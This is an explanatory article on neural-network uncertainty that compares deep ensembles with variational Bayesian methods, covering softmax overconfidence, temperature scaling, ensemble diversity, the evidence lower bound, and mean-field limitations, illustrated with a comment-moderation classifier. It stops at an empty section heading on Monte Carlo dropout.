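# Deep ensembles and variational Bayesian approximations: calibration and out-of-distribution detection in neural networks

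## The problem of overconfident classifiers and the two remedies compared

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes and attaches a probability to each class. Those probabilities are often too high, so noticeably fewer than 95% of the answers given a probability of 95% may be right. Deep ensembles and variational Bayesian approximations are two ways to improve them. A deep ensemble is a set of networks of the same design, each trained independently from different random starting weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the user averages their probabilities. A variational approximation uses a single training run to produce a probability distribution over the weights instead of one fixed value for each. Training the ensemble takes several times as much computation. Whether the extra computation helps depends on the data and on what the probabilities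 are for.

A website might moderate comments with a neural network classifier trained on past comments that moderators labelled as abusive or acceptable. The classifier estimates the probability that each new comment is abusive. The site removes comments with a very high probability, leaves up those with a very low one, and sends the rest to a person. This works only if the probabilities are reliable enough to decide which comments can skip human review.

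### From raw outputs to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The classifier's confidence is the largest of the K probabilities. With logits of 3 for "abusive" and 0 for "acceptable", the probability of abuse is about 0.95. Doubling both logits raises it to 0.998.

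The softmax formula guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to one, so a confidence of 0.95 need not correspond to a success rate of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed overconfidence to the fast growth of the exponential, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Their classifier of film reviews got 11.9% of test reviews wrong, with an average confidence of 74% on those errors.

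Training worsens overconfidence. The usual training objective is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can lower the NLL further mainly by pushing the logits further apart, which raises confidence whether or not accuracy on new data improves. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this on a set of photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same test images got worse. They did not claim a cause, but found that larger networks and weaker regularisation (the penalties that keep weights small) were associated with more overconfidence.

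The evidence since 2017 is more mixed. Newer image networks are often better calibrated from the start. According to Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, language models are fairly well calibrated after pre-training, but reinforcement learning then damages their calibration. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), which treats language models that classify text from a few examples in the prompt, still describes overconfidence as typical.

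### Three demands on uncertainty

The moderation site needs different things from its probabilities at different times, and a method can supply one of them without the others.

On comments like those in the training set, the classifier needs to be calibrated, which means that about 80 of every 100 comments it labels with confidence 0.8 should have the right label. More generally, predictions made with confidence p should be correct with probability p, for every p. Calibration describes groups of predictions and is a weak requirement on its own. If 5% of comments are abusive, a classifier that gives every comment a 5% chance of abuse is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling abusive comments from the rest. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of confidence.

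When users invent new slang, the labels stay the same but the comments come from a different source than the training comments did, which is called distribution shift. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), which tests 20 language models on hate speech, gives the example of "gammon", which in Britain went from a word for ham to a political insult. On Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts (a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flags that were right) fell from 0.76 to 0.60, while its score on non-hateful posts stayed at about 0.74. Part of the fall probably reflects a change in the sample. FLAN-T5-small caught no hateful post in any year, yet its score on non-hateful posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. This suggests that hateful posts became rarer in the data, which by itself lowers F1 on those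 posts. A second experiment avoids this problem by replacing a word in each sentence with a newly coined one of the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time.

These tests measure the accuracy of labels and do not directly measure the quality of probabilities. But if accuracy drops and confidence does not drop with it, the classifier loses calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which accuracy and calibration got worse together under shift. The second demand is therefore calibration under distribution shift. The site can accept more errors on the new slang as long as the classifier's confidence falls to match.

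Suppose someone posts in Finnish on a site whose comment classifier was trained only on English. The softmax still returns two probabilities that sum to one, because it has no output for a comment outside the classifier's competence. The site needs out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs that belong to none of the trained classes or come from another domain. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term. Their baseline treats low softmax confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar input.

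The baseline works better than the noise experiment would suggest, because detection only requires ranking familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones by confidence. The film-review classifier had an average confidence of 62% on product reviews, which is too high to take at face value. Yet a random film review received higher confidence than a random product review about 95% of the time. The ranking is much less reliable when the unfamiliar text resembles the training text. A network that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, had an average confidence of 93% on words from weblogs. It gave a random *Journal* word higher confidence than a random weblog word only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

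The line between distribution shift and OOD depends partly on what the classifier is for. An abusive comment in Finnish is still abusive, so one could treat it as an extreme shift and expect the classifier to label it. If the classifier can't handle Finnish, the site's operators would rather it flag the comment as OOD.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on synthetic two-class data, including a neural network ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout (a less computationally demanding relative of the variational approach, described below). All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the neural methods consistently gave higher uncertainty for points far from the training data. The study used only three datasets, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from it, but it is enough to show that good calibration on familiar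 data does not guarantee good OOD behaviour.

### Temperature scaling, the cheap alternative

Any remedy that takes a lot of computation has to beat temperature scaling, which takes almost none. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted label stays the same. At T = 2, the classifier's confidence on the comment with logits 3 and 0 drops from 0.95 to 0.82. The user picks the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled data. Mattei and Loureiro show that this optimisation is easy and has a single best value whenever the held-out data contain at least one error. If there are no errors, T goes towards zero and the classifier becomes even more confident, which is a hazard when the held-out set is small.

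In Guo and colleagues' original experiments on text, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% on two-class film-review sentiment and from 8.0% to 4.1% on newsgroup posts in 20 categories. It did not help on Reuters news stories, where the ECE was already below 1%.

Its weakness is that one number, fitted on familiar data, has to serve for everything. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, ran into this with Reddit posts. They calibrated three language models separately by temperature scaling and averaged their probabilities. On posts from the same source the average was underconfident and needed a temperature of 0.886. On an outside Reddit dataset with different authors it was overconfident and needed one above 1. No single temperature fits both. (The three models differ in their pre-training,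 so this is not a deep ensemble in the strict sense, but the difficulty does not obviously depend on that.)

Rescaling the outputs also faces a theoretical obstacle far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. If an input is scaled up along a straight line from the origin, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes linearly with distance. For almost every direction, the gap between the top logit and the rest then grows without limit, and the confidence tends to 1. Dividing the logits by T slows this but cannot prevent it. The theorem requires inputs that can grow indefinitely. Pixel values and words looked up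 in a fixed table of vectors cannot, so the theorem does not directly predict what happens to the Finnish comment. It does show that rescaling the outputs cannot add information that the network never computed.

### Noisy labels and limited data

A single network has no way to separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy labels, as when a sarcastic compliment splits the moderators evenly and labelling another ten thousand comments would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. For example, a comment may contain a word that hardly appears in the training data, and a few dozen labelled examples would be enough to resolve the uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the division is a modelling convention. If the classifier were given the whole conversation instead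 of one comment, much of the apparent noise in the labels might turn out to have been missing context.

Limited data need separate treatment, as a simple count shows. If a new word appears once in the training set, in an abusive comment, the observed frequency of abuse is 1 out of 1, and an estimate that copies this frequency treats abuse as certain. If we instead start by treating every rate of abuse between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the estimate after s abusive comments out of N is (s + 1)/(N + 2). This gives 2/3 after one out of one and 10/11 after nine out of nine. Grefsrud and colleagues use this calculation to argue that a pull towards even odds is desirable when data are scarce and negligible when they are plentiful.

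### Averaging over weights

Bayesian statistics extends the same reasoning to a whole network. Write w for all the weights and D for the training data. The prior p(w) states how plausible each setting of the weights is before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the probability that those weights give to the observed labels, and the result is the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To classify a new input x, one asks every possible network for its probabilities and weights each answer by the plausibility of that network:

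p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The predictive average is the mean of the predictions from all plausible networks. In a classifier for abusive comments, every plausible network might give a sarcastic compliment a 0.5 probability of being abusive, while half might give a comment containing a new word 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both comments, but any single network would have been confident about the second, and its answer would have depended on accidents of training. Averaging removes this unjustified confidence, and the disagreement among the networks also indicates that the uncertainty comes from limited data.

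For a real network, this integral has no closed-form solution because the network is a complicated nonlinear function of its weights. The denominator p(D) is itself an integral over all weight settings. Trying every combination of weights is infeasible because even ten values for each of a hundred million weights give 10^100,000,000 combinations. Nearly all of these settings classify badly and contribute almost nothing to the integral, while the good ones are scattered across many separate regions, or modes.

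### Several trainings or one

Both remedies replace the integral with an average over a handful of networks. They differ in where the networks come from.

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of M separately trained networks, often five. It requires about M times as much computation for training and prediction as a single network, and about M times as much storage. The method does not explicitly use a prior or a posterior, although one can interpret the networks as samples from different modes of the posterior.

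A variational approximation uses optimisation to find a distribution over the weights, within a simple family, that is close to the posterior. In the simplest form, mean-field, each weight has its own independent mean and spread, which doubles the number of values to learn. Prediction requires drawing several sets of weights and averaging their results, so the savings over an ensemble are mainly in training and storage. Monte Carlo dropout needs fewer resources still. Dropout switches off random units during training, and leaving it on at prediction time gives a different network on each pass. One can also interpret this as a variational approximation.

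Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard, based on several independent comparisons, but they add that the advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. The standard tests behind their ratings use images. Results could differ for text, because most text classifiers now start from a network that has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training this network on a smaller task, such as predicting the moderators' labels. This reduces the computation needed for an ensemble, since only the short final training needs repeating. It may also make the ensemble less useful, since members that start from the same pre-trained weights are less independent than members that start from random ones.

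The comparison also matters to safety researchers. If an AI system scores situations with a learned model of human values, its designers want to know how far to trust each score and where the model stops being valid. One safety-focused review of the uncertainty literature tentatively favoured ensembles, but noted that the comparisons relied on toy problems and that different papers used different measures. It recommended tests on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and decision problems that specify what good behaviour on unfamiliar data would be. The moderation site faces the same practical choice between several full trainings and one training that yields a distribution.

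## How a deep ensemble produces uncertainty

Engineers had long averaged the predictions of several neural networks to improve accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) tested whether this also gives better probabilities. Their method needs few changes to ordinary training code.

### The recipe

The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The NLL and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the 0-or-1 labels, are both proper scoring rules. For example, if 70% of comments like a given one are abusive, predicting a probability q of abuse gives an expected NLL of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. Most classifiers are already trained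 on the NLL, so this step requires no change to their training loss.

The user then sets up M networks of the same design, five by default, and draws random starting weights for each. Every network trains on the whole training set, with the examples in its own random order. The networks never interact, so they can train at the same time on different machines. To classify an input x, the user runs all M networks and averages their probabilities with equal weights:

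p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p_m(y | x)

Older ensemble methods included extra steps to make their members differ. In a random forest, each decision tree trains on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried resampling with neural networks and got worse results. A resample of N examples, drawn with replacement, misses any given example with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37 for large N, so each network would train on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights and shuffling already made the networks differ enough.

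The original method also included optional adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples shifted slightly in a direction that raises the loss. This helped on some datasets, but later definitions of a deep ensemble leave it out.

### The original comparison with Monte Carlo dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, the main alternative in 2016, on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers. They used as many networks in the ensemble as random passes in dropout. The ensemble had a lower error rate, NLL and Brier score on both datasets. They then tested the handwritten-digit classifiers on images of letters. As they added networks, the ensemble's probabilities for the letters spread out over the ten digits. Dropout still gave some letters a probability close to 1 of being a particular digit, so keeping only its most confident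 predictions would still have left many wrong ones.

Limited computing power meant that only the ensemble was tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One network got 22.2% of the test images wrong, with an NLL of 0.959. Five networks together got 19.1% wrong, with an NLL of 0.809, and ten improved these only slightly, to 18.7% and 0.789.

By current standards, the comparison's design favours the ensemble. Five networks need five training runs, while dropout needs one, and the study did not apply temperature scaling to either method. It also did not test a mean-field variational network. It left variational inference out of its regression benchmarks because dropout had already outperformed it on them.

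### Splitting the uncertainty of an average

Suppose three members give a comment probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of being abusive. Their average is 0.633. Entropy measures how uncertain such a prediction is:

H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For two classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when both are equally likely.

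The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.657 nats, close to the maximum. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.325, since 0.1 is as decisive as 0.9. The remaining 0.332 comes from the members' disagreement:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + disagreement

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much our uncertainty about the label falls, on average, when we learn which randomly chosen member made the prediction.

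If all three members had predicted 0.633, the average and its entropy would be the same, but the disagreement would be zero. The members' average entropy and their disagreement are the usual estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the members' errors differ. If all three assign 0.99 to the same wrong label, the disagreement is zero and the output gives the user no sign of the error. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this split applies to any method that produces several predictions, including dropout and sampling from a variational approximation.

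### Why the average has a lower NLL

If the comment is in fact abusive, the ensemble's NLL is −ln 0.633 = 0.457. The members' NLLs are 0.105, 0.105 and 2.303, which average 0.838. If the comment is acceptable, the figures are 1.003 for the ensemble and 1.570 for the members' average. The ensemble does better in both cases, and this holds in general. The function −ln is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Jensen's inequality then gives, for the true label y,

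−ln[(1/M) Σ p_m(y)] ≤ (1/M) Σ [−ln p_m(y)]

This inequality holds for every input and label, so it also holds for the average over any test set, whether or not the inputs resemble the training data. The difference between the two sides is the Jensen gap, which is 0.381 here if the comment is abusive. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) use it in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* to write the ensemble's loss as the members' average loss minus the gap. For the NLL, the gap is zero only when all members give the true label the same probability.

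The inequality doesn't guarantee that the ensemble beats its best member. On the abusive comment, both members that gave 0.9 have a much lower NLL than the ensemble. Over a whole test set, this rarely matters if the members are about equally good. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The individual networks had an NLL of 1.17, varying by about 0.01, and averaging their predictions gave an NLL of 0.78.

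It matters more when the members are unequal. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, averaged four network designs on CIFAR-100 with equal weights. One of them was LeNet, a small design from the 1990s that was far less accurate than the others. The mixture had an NLL of 0.724, while the best design had 0.623 without the other three. (Each design was itself represented by an ensemble of ten networks, and a mixture of designs is not a deep ensemble in the strict sense.)

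### Averaging lowers confidence

Jensen's inequality gives no similar guarantee for calibration. In the example, each member has a confidence of 0.9, but one chooses a different class from the other two, so the ensemble's confidence is 0.633. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, because no member can give the ensemble's chosen class more probability than it gives its own top class.

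Accuracy, meanwhile, usually goes up. If the members were overconfident, lower confidence and higher accuracy bring the two closer together. If the members were already calibrated, the ensemble ends up underconfident. Wu and Gales prove a version of this. Suppose that each member's average confidence over the test set equals its accuracy, and that the same is true of the ensemble. Then

ensemble accuracy = ensemble confidence ≤ average member confidence = average member accuracy

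So when an ensemble's members are calibrated in this sense, the ensemble can be calibrated too only if its accuracy is no higher than their average accuracy. Ensembles are used partly to improve accuracy, so an ensemble of calibrated members is normally somewhat underconfident.

Their experiments on CIFAR-100 show that averaging networks' predictions can either worsen or improve calibration. They trained on 45,000 images, kept 5,000 for calibration and tested on 10,000. Single LeNet networks were 42% accurate and fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 2.9%. Averaging their predictions raised the accuracy to 49% but also raised the ECE to 11.6%. Single networks of a much larger design, DenseNet-100, were overconfident, with an ECE of 11.7%. Averaging their predictions raised the accuracy from 76% to 81% and cut the ECE to 2.5%.

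Rahaman and Thiery argue that deep ensembles got their reputation for good calibration because early studies nearly always started from mildly overconfident networks, and averaging the networks' predictions makes them less confident. For two classes, they use a measure of miscalibration that is positive for overconfident predictions and negative for underconfident ones. They show that averaging lowers this measure by the mean squared difference between the probabilities predicted by two members drawn at random (with replacement), so the ensemble shifts further towards underconfidence when its members differ more.

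This can become a practical problem with modern training methods such as mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions and tends to produce underconfident networks. When Rahaman and Thiery trained with mixup on only 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, averaging raised the ECE from 5.4% to 17.8%. Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness. With mixup on the full dataset, its ECE rose from 4.9% for individual predictions to 9.1% for the average of twenty. A comparison of ensembles and dropout that reports only raw ECE may therefore reflect the confidence of the individual networks more than the merits of either method.

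### Calibrating before or after averaging

Temperature scaling can correct the underconfidence, but the obvious way of using it makes things worse. Rahaman and Thiery compared several orders of averaging and scaling. On the full CIFAR-100 training data, without mixup, they got these results:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
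| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating each member separately and then averaging gave the worst ECE in the table, worse than the uncalibrated single networks. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave the lowest NLL. That temperature is typically below 1, so it sharpens the prediction. Boulila and colleagues' average of separately calibrated language models fits the same pattern, as it was underconfident on familiar posts.

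The temperature should be fitted to the ensemble's own predictions, but it can still be applied to the members. Rahaman and Thiery also tried dividing every member's logits by one shared temperature, chosen to minimize the NLL of the averaged prediction. This left the individual members slightly overconfident, but averaging cancelled the excess, and the method performed about as well as scaling the average. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms that the two approaches perform comparably. Scaling the members before averaging can occasionally change the predicted class, which scaling the average never does, but it lets the user check each member separately.

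In the table, a single temperature-scaled network has a lower ECE (2.1%) than the best ensemble (3.4%) and needs only one training run. The reason to train an ensemble is its better accuracy and NLL, which the single network did not come close to at any temperature. The largest part of the NLL gain came from averaging, since the final temperature only lowered NLL from 0.782 to 0.770.

A single temperature also has to adjust both parts of the uncertainty, the members' average entropy and their disagreement. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) adds a second constant that adjusts the disagreement separately.

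### Where diversity comes from

The training loss has many minima, and the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a training run reaches. Ensemble members can therefore fit the training data equally well and still differ on new inputs. If the loss had only one minimum, every run would end at the same network and averaging would achieve nothing.

A standard deep ensemble leaves out another source of variation, the differences between networks trained on different samples of data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much it misses. They made several randomly reweighted versions of each training set and trained an ensemble on each, which let them separate disagreement due to the data from disagreement due to training randomness. On average, the disagreement due to the data was 0.21 times as large as that due to training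 randomness for CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), 0.50 times for ImageNet and 0.55 times for a set of 900 skin-lesion images. A standard deep ensemble, trained on the unaltered data, captured most of the disagreement due to training randomness.

For the fourth dataset, AG News (120,000 news articles in four categories), they fine-tuned TinyBERT, a small pre-trained language model. The ratio was 0.42, so training randomness dominated even though all members started from the same pre-trained weights and only the added output layer was randomly initialized. This is mildly reassuring about ensembles of fine-tuned text classifiers, but both parts of the ratio could be small, so the members may still disagree too little to be useful.

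The Jensen gap grows as members differ. Abe and colleagues tested the effect of training members to differ more or less, using 574 ensembles of image classifiers, mostly with four members each. They trained the members jointly and added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and made no significant difference to 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.2% under the strongest reward. Penalising disagreement left 74% of the large-network ensembles at least as good as before.

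Forcing ensemble members to disagree does harm when their predictions are already confident and correct. Suppose three members all give the true label a probability of 0.99. The ensemble's NLL is 0.010 and the Jensen gap is zero. The members can disagree substantially only if at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. If one drops to 0.70, the gap grows to 0.013, but the members' average NLL rises from 0.010 to 0.126, and the ensemble's NLL rises to 0.113. Large networks make mostly confident, correct predictions, so most of the forced disagreement raises the NLL in this way. Ideally, the extra disagreement would fall only on inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but a training method that could identify those inputs would already be a perfect error detector. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on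 which forced disagreement was greatest. Small networks make more unsure or mistaken predictions, which disagreement can help correct.

Mixing network designs adds diversity without making any member worse. In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues built more than a thousand ensembles from existing image networks. At equal member quality, mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones. Yet the best ensembles usually consisted of the strongest networks available, which made nearly identical predictions. As networks improve, then, more of an ensemble's quality comes from its individual members and less from their disagreement. The evidence is from images, with a smaller check on tabular data, so text classifiers could behave differently.

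## How variational approximations produce uncertainty

In a variational approximation, training searches a simple family of distributions over the weights, usually Gaussians, for the member q(w) closest to the posterior p(w | D).

### The evidence lower bound

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between two log-densities over draws from the first distribution:

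KL[q ‖ p] = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. We can't compute the divergence from q to the posterior directly, because the posterior contains the intractable p(D). Substituting Bayes' rule for ln p(w | D) isolates the problem:

ln p(D) = { E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] } + KL[q(w) ‖ p(w | D)]

Because the left-hand side does not depend on q, raising the expression in braces lowers the last term, the divergence from the posterior, by the same amount. That divergence is never negative, so the expression in braces never exceeds ln p(D), the log of the evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

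The first part of the ELBO, the expected log-likelihood, is minus the total NLL on the training data, averaged over networks drawn from q. If training maximised only this part, q would shrink onto a single best-fitting network. The second part, the divergence from the prior, works against that. For one weight with mean μ, standard deviation σ and a standard normal prior, the divergence is

½(μ² + σ² − 1) − ln σ

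With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 1.93 nats, and narrowing σ to 0.01 raises it to 4.23. A weight's distribution therefore becomes narrow only if the improvement in fit exceeds the added divergence. If a weight acts only on a word that never appears in the training comments, it does not affect the fit, so the best q for it is the prior. The likelihood part grows with the number of examples while the divergence does not, so the prior matters less as data accumulate.

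### Bayes by Backprop

Gradient descent needs to know how the ELBO changes with μ and σ, but the expected log-likelihood is an average over random draws that themselves depend on μ and σ. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, handled this by reparameterisation, which moves all the randomness into noise that does not depend on anything learned. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, stores a mean μ and a number ρ for every weight and repeats four steps:

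1. Draw a noise value ε for each weight from a standard normal distribution.
2. Set w = μ + σε, with σ = ln(1 + e^ρ), which is positive for any ρ.
3. Compute F = ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w), a one-draw estimate of the negative ELBO.
4. Move μ against the gradient ∂F/∂w + ∂F/∂μ, and ρ against (∂F/∂w) · ε/(1 + e^−ρ) + ∂F/∂ρ.

Ordinary training code already computes most of ∂F/∂w, so the method needs little extra code. The network learns its uncertainty through the factor ε in the last step. If the data determine a weight sharply, the slope of the loss is positive when the noise raises the weight and negative when the noise lowers it. The product of slope and noise is positive in both cases, so σ shrinks. For a weight that has little effect on the loss, these products average out to about zero, and the prior widens σ.

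Blundell and colleagues measured the method's error rate, but not its calibration, on handwritten digits. With two hidden layers of 1,200 units, the error rate was 1.32%, against 1.36% for dropout and 1.88% for plain training. This result depended on a prior that mixed one narrow and one wide Gaussian. With a single Gaussian prior, the error rate was 2.04%, worse than plain training. The learned spreads carried information, since deleting the 95% of weights with the smallest ratio of |μ| to σ only raised the error rate from 1.24% to 1.29%.

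To classify a new comment, the user draws S sets of weights and averages the predictions:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w_s)

The user can also skip the sampling and set every weight to its mean, which takes one pass but discards the learned spread.

A few draws may not be enough. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared the options on ImageNet, using a more recent variational method described below. The mean network was 77.2% accurate with an ECE of 3.5%. Averaging two draws cut the ECE to 1.2% but also cut accuracy to 76.4%, and with four draws accuracy was still only 76.9%. (Their paper proposes a way to approximate the average in a single pass.)

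### The cost of treating weights as independent

Bayes by Backprop is a mean-field method, so q has no correlations between weights. Real posteriors have many, because a change in one weight can often be offset by a change in another. Take two weights whose posterior is Gaussian, each with variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.9. Write Λ for the inverse of their covariance matrix. If q gives the weights independent variances s₁² and s₂², its divergence from the posterior is

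½(Λ₁₁s₁² + Λ₂₂s₂² − ln s₁² − ln s₂²) + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to s₁² to zero gives s₁² = 1/Λ₁₁. Here Λ₁₁ = 1/(1 − 0.9²), so

s₁² = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

The best mean-field Gaussian gives each weight only 19% of its true variance, which is the variance that weight would have if we knew the other exactly.

The divergence averages over draws from q, so it heavily penalises any q that puts much of its probability on weights that are very unlikely under the posterior. The posterior is a long, thin ellipse along the diagonal. Its density at (1, 1) is 59% of the peak, but at (1, −1) it is about 1/22,000 of the peak. An independent q with the correct variances would give both points the same density, and its divergence would be 3.43 nats. Shrinking q to fit inside the ellipse reduces the divergence to 0.83 nats.

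The effect on predictions depends on how the network uses the weights. The mean-field variance is 0.38 for both the sum and the difference of the weights. The true variance of the sum is 3.8, so the approximation underestimates the variance of an output that depends on the sum by a factor of ten. The true variance of the difference is 0.2, so the estimate for an output that depends on the difference is nearly twice too high. Mean-field is therefore overconfident about combinations of weights that the data constrain weakly, and somewhat underconfident about combinations that the data constrain well.

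The same penalty on implausible weights tends to confine q to one mode. Suppose the posterior over one weight has two equal peaks, each with standard deviation 1, ten units apart. A Gaussian that matches one peak has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks has a divergence of 3.3 nats, because many of its draws land in the empty middle. Missing modes adds little divergence even when there are many of them. A q that perfectly matches one of a million equal, well-separated modes has a divergence of only ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

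### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

A classifier trained on two separate groups of inputs should make less certain predictions for inputs that fall between them. Researchers call this in-between uncertainty.

 

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field networks did well on standard regression benchmarks but could fail catastrophically on test points from a gap in the middle of the training data.

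Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the family itself is to blame. Take two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. At any point on the line that is closer to the origin than both, the variance of a mean-field network's output cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. If the network is nearly certain at both, it must be nearly certain in between. The core of the proof is short. For fixed first-layer weights, the output variance at x is

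Σ Var[w_i] · ReLU(a_i(x))² + Var[b]

where a_i(x) is the input to hidden unit i, w_i is that unit's output weight and b is a constant offset. Each a_i is linear in x, so each squared term is convex, and a sum of convex functions cannot have a hump in the middle. Correlated output weights would add negative terms, which could produce one. Foong and colleagues also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior on small networks. It did show the extra uncertainty between clusters, so the model and prior were not at fault.

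Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, replied that restricting the weights to be independent matters much less in deep networks. Predictions depend on the function the network computes, and independent weights in several layers can produce correlated effects. For example, if two paths through a network have strengths ab and ac, with a, b and c independent, the shared factor a makes the strengths correlated whenever b and c have non-zero means. Farquhar and colleagues proved that in a linear network, three layers of independent weights are enough to allow correlations between every pair of entries in the combined weight matrix. They also sampled the posteriors of small networks of about 1,000 weights. The loss from replacing a fully correlated Gaussian with an independent one was large for shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth.

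Their evidence from large networks is weaker for calibration than for accuracy. Part of it uses SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights from late in an ordinary training run. On ImageNet, SWAG had similar accuracy and NLL with and without correlations between weights, but including them cut the ECE from 4.6% to 2.0% on one network design and from 5.7% to 2.8% on another.

Foong and colleagues prove that mean-field networks with two hidden layers can represent the missing uncertainty if the layers are wide enough, but they argue that training does not find these solutions. In their two-cluster regression problem, mean-field networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and extra depth did not help. When they started training from a solution with the right uncertainty, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. *Understanding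 Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more favourable example, in which a three-layer mean-field network showed substantial uncertainty between clusters, though still less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Foong and colleagues also tested whether the defect matters in practice. Using data about ship engines, they added the label of the input each model was most uncertain about, and repeated this 50 times. With one hidden layer, the mean-field network ended with a test error of 0.94, against 0.15 when the inputs to label were chosen at random. (Always predicting the average would give about 1.) With four hidden layers the errors were 0.31 and 0.32, so choosing inputs by uncertainty was no longer harmful but still gave no benefit. With exact inference in an infinitely wide network, it cut the error to about a third of that from random choice at every depth.

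The two papers measured different things, so both could be right. Depth may make the mean-field approximation good enough for typical test images while leaving it overconfident in gaps in the training data, where few test images fall. Neither paper tested the approximation on text.

### Monte Carlo dropout

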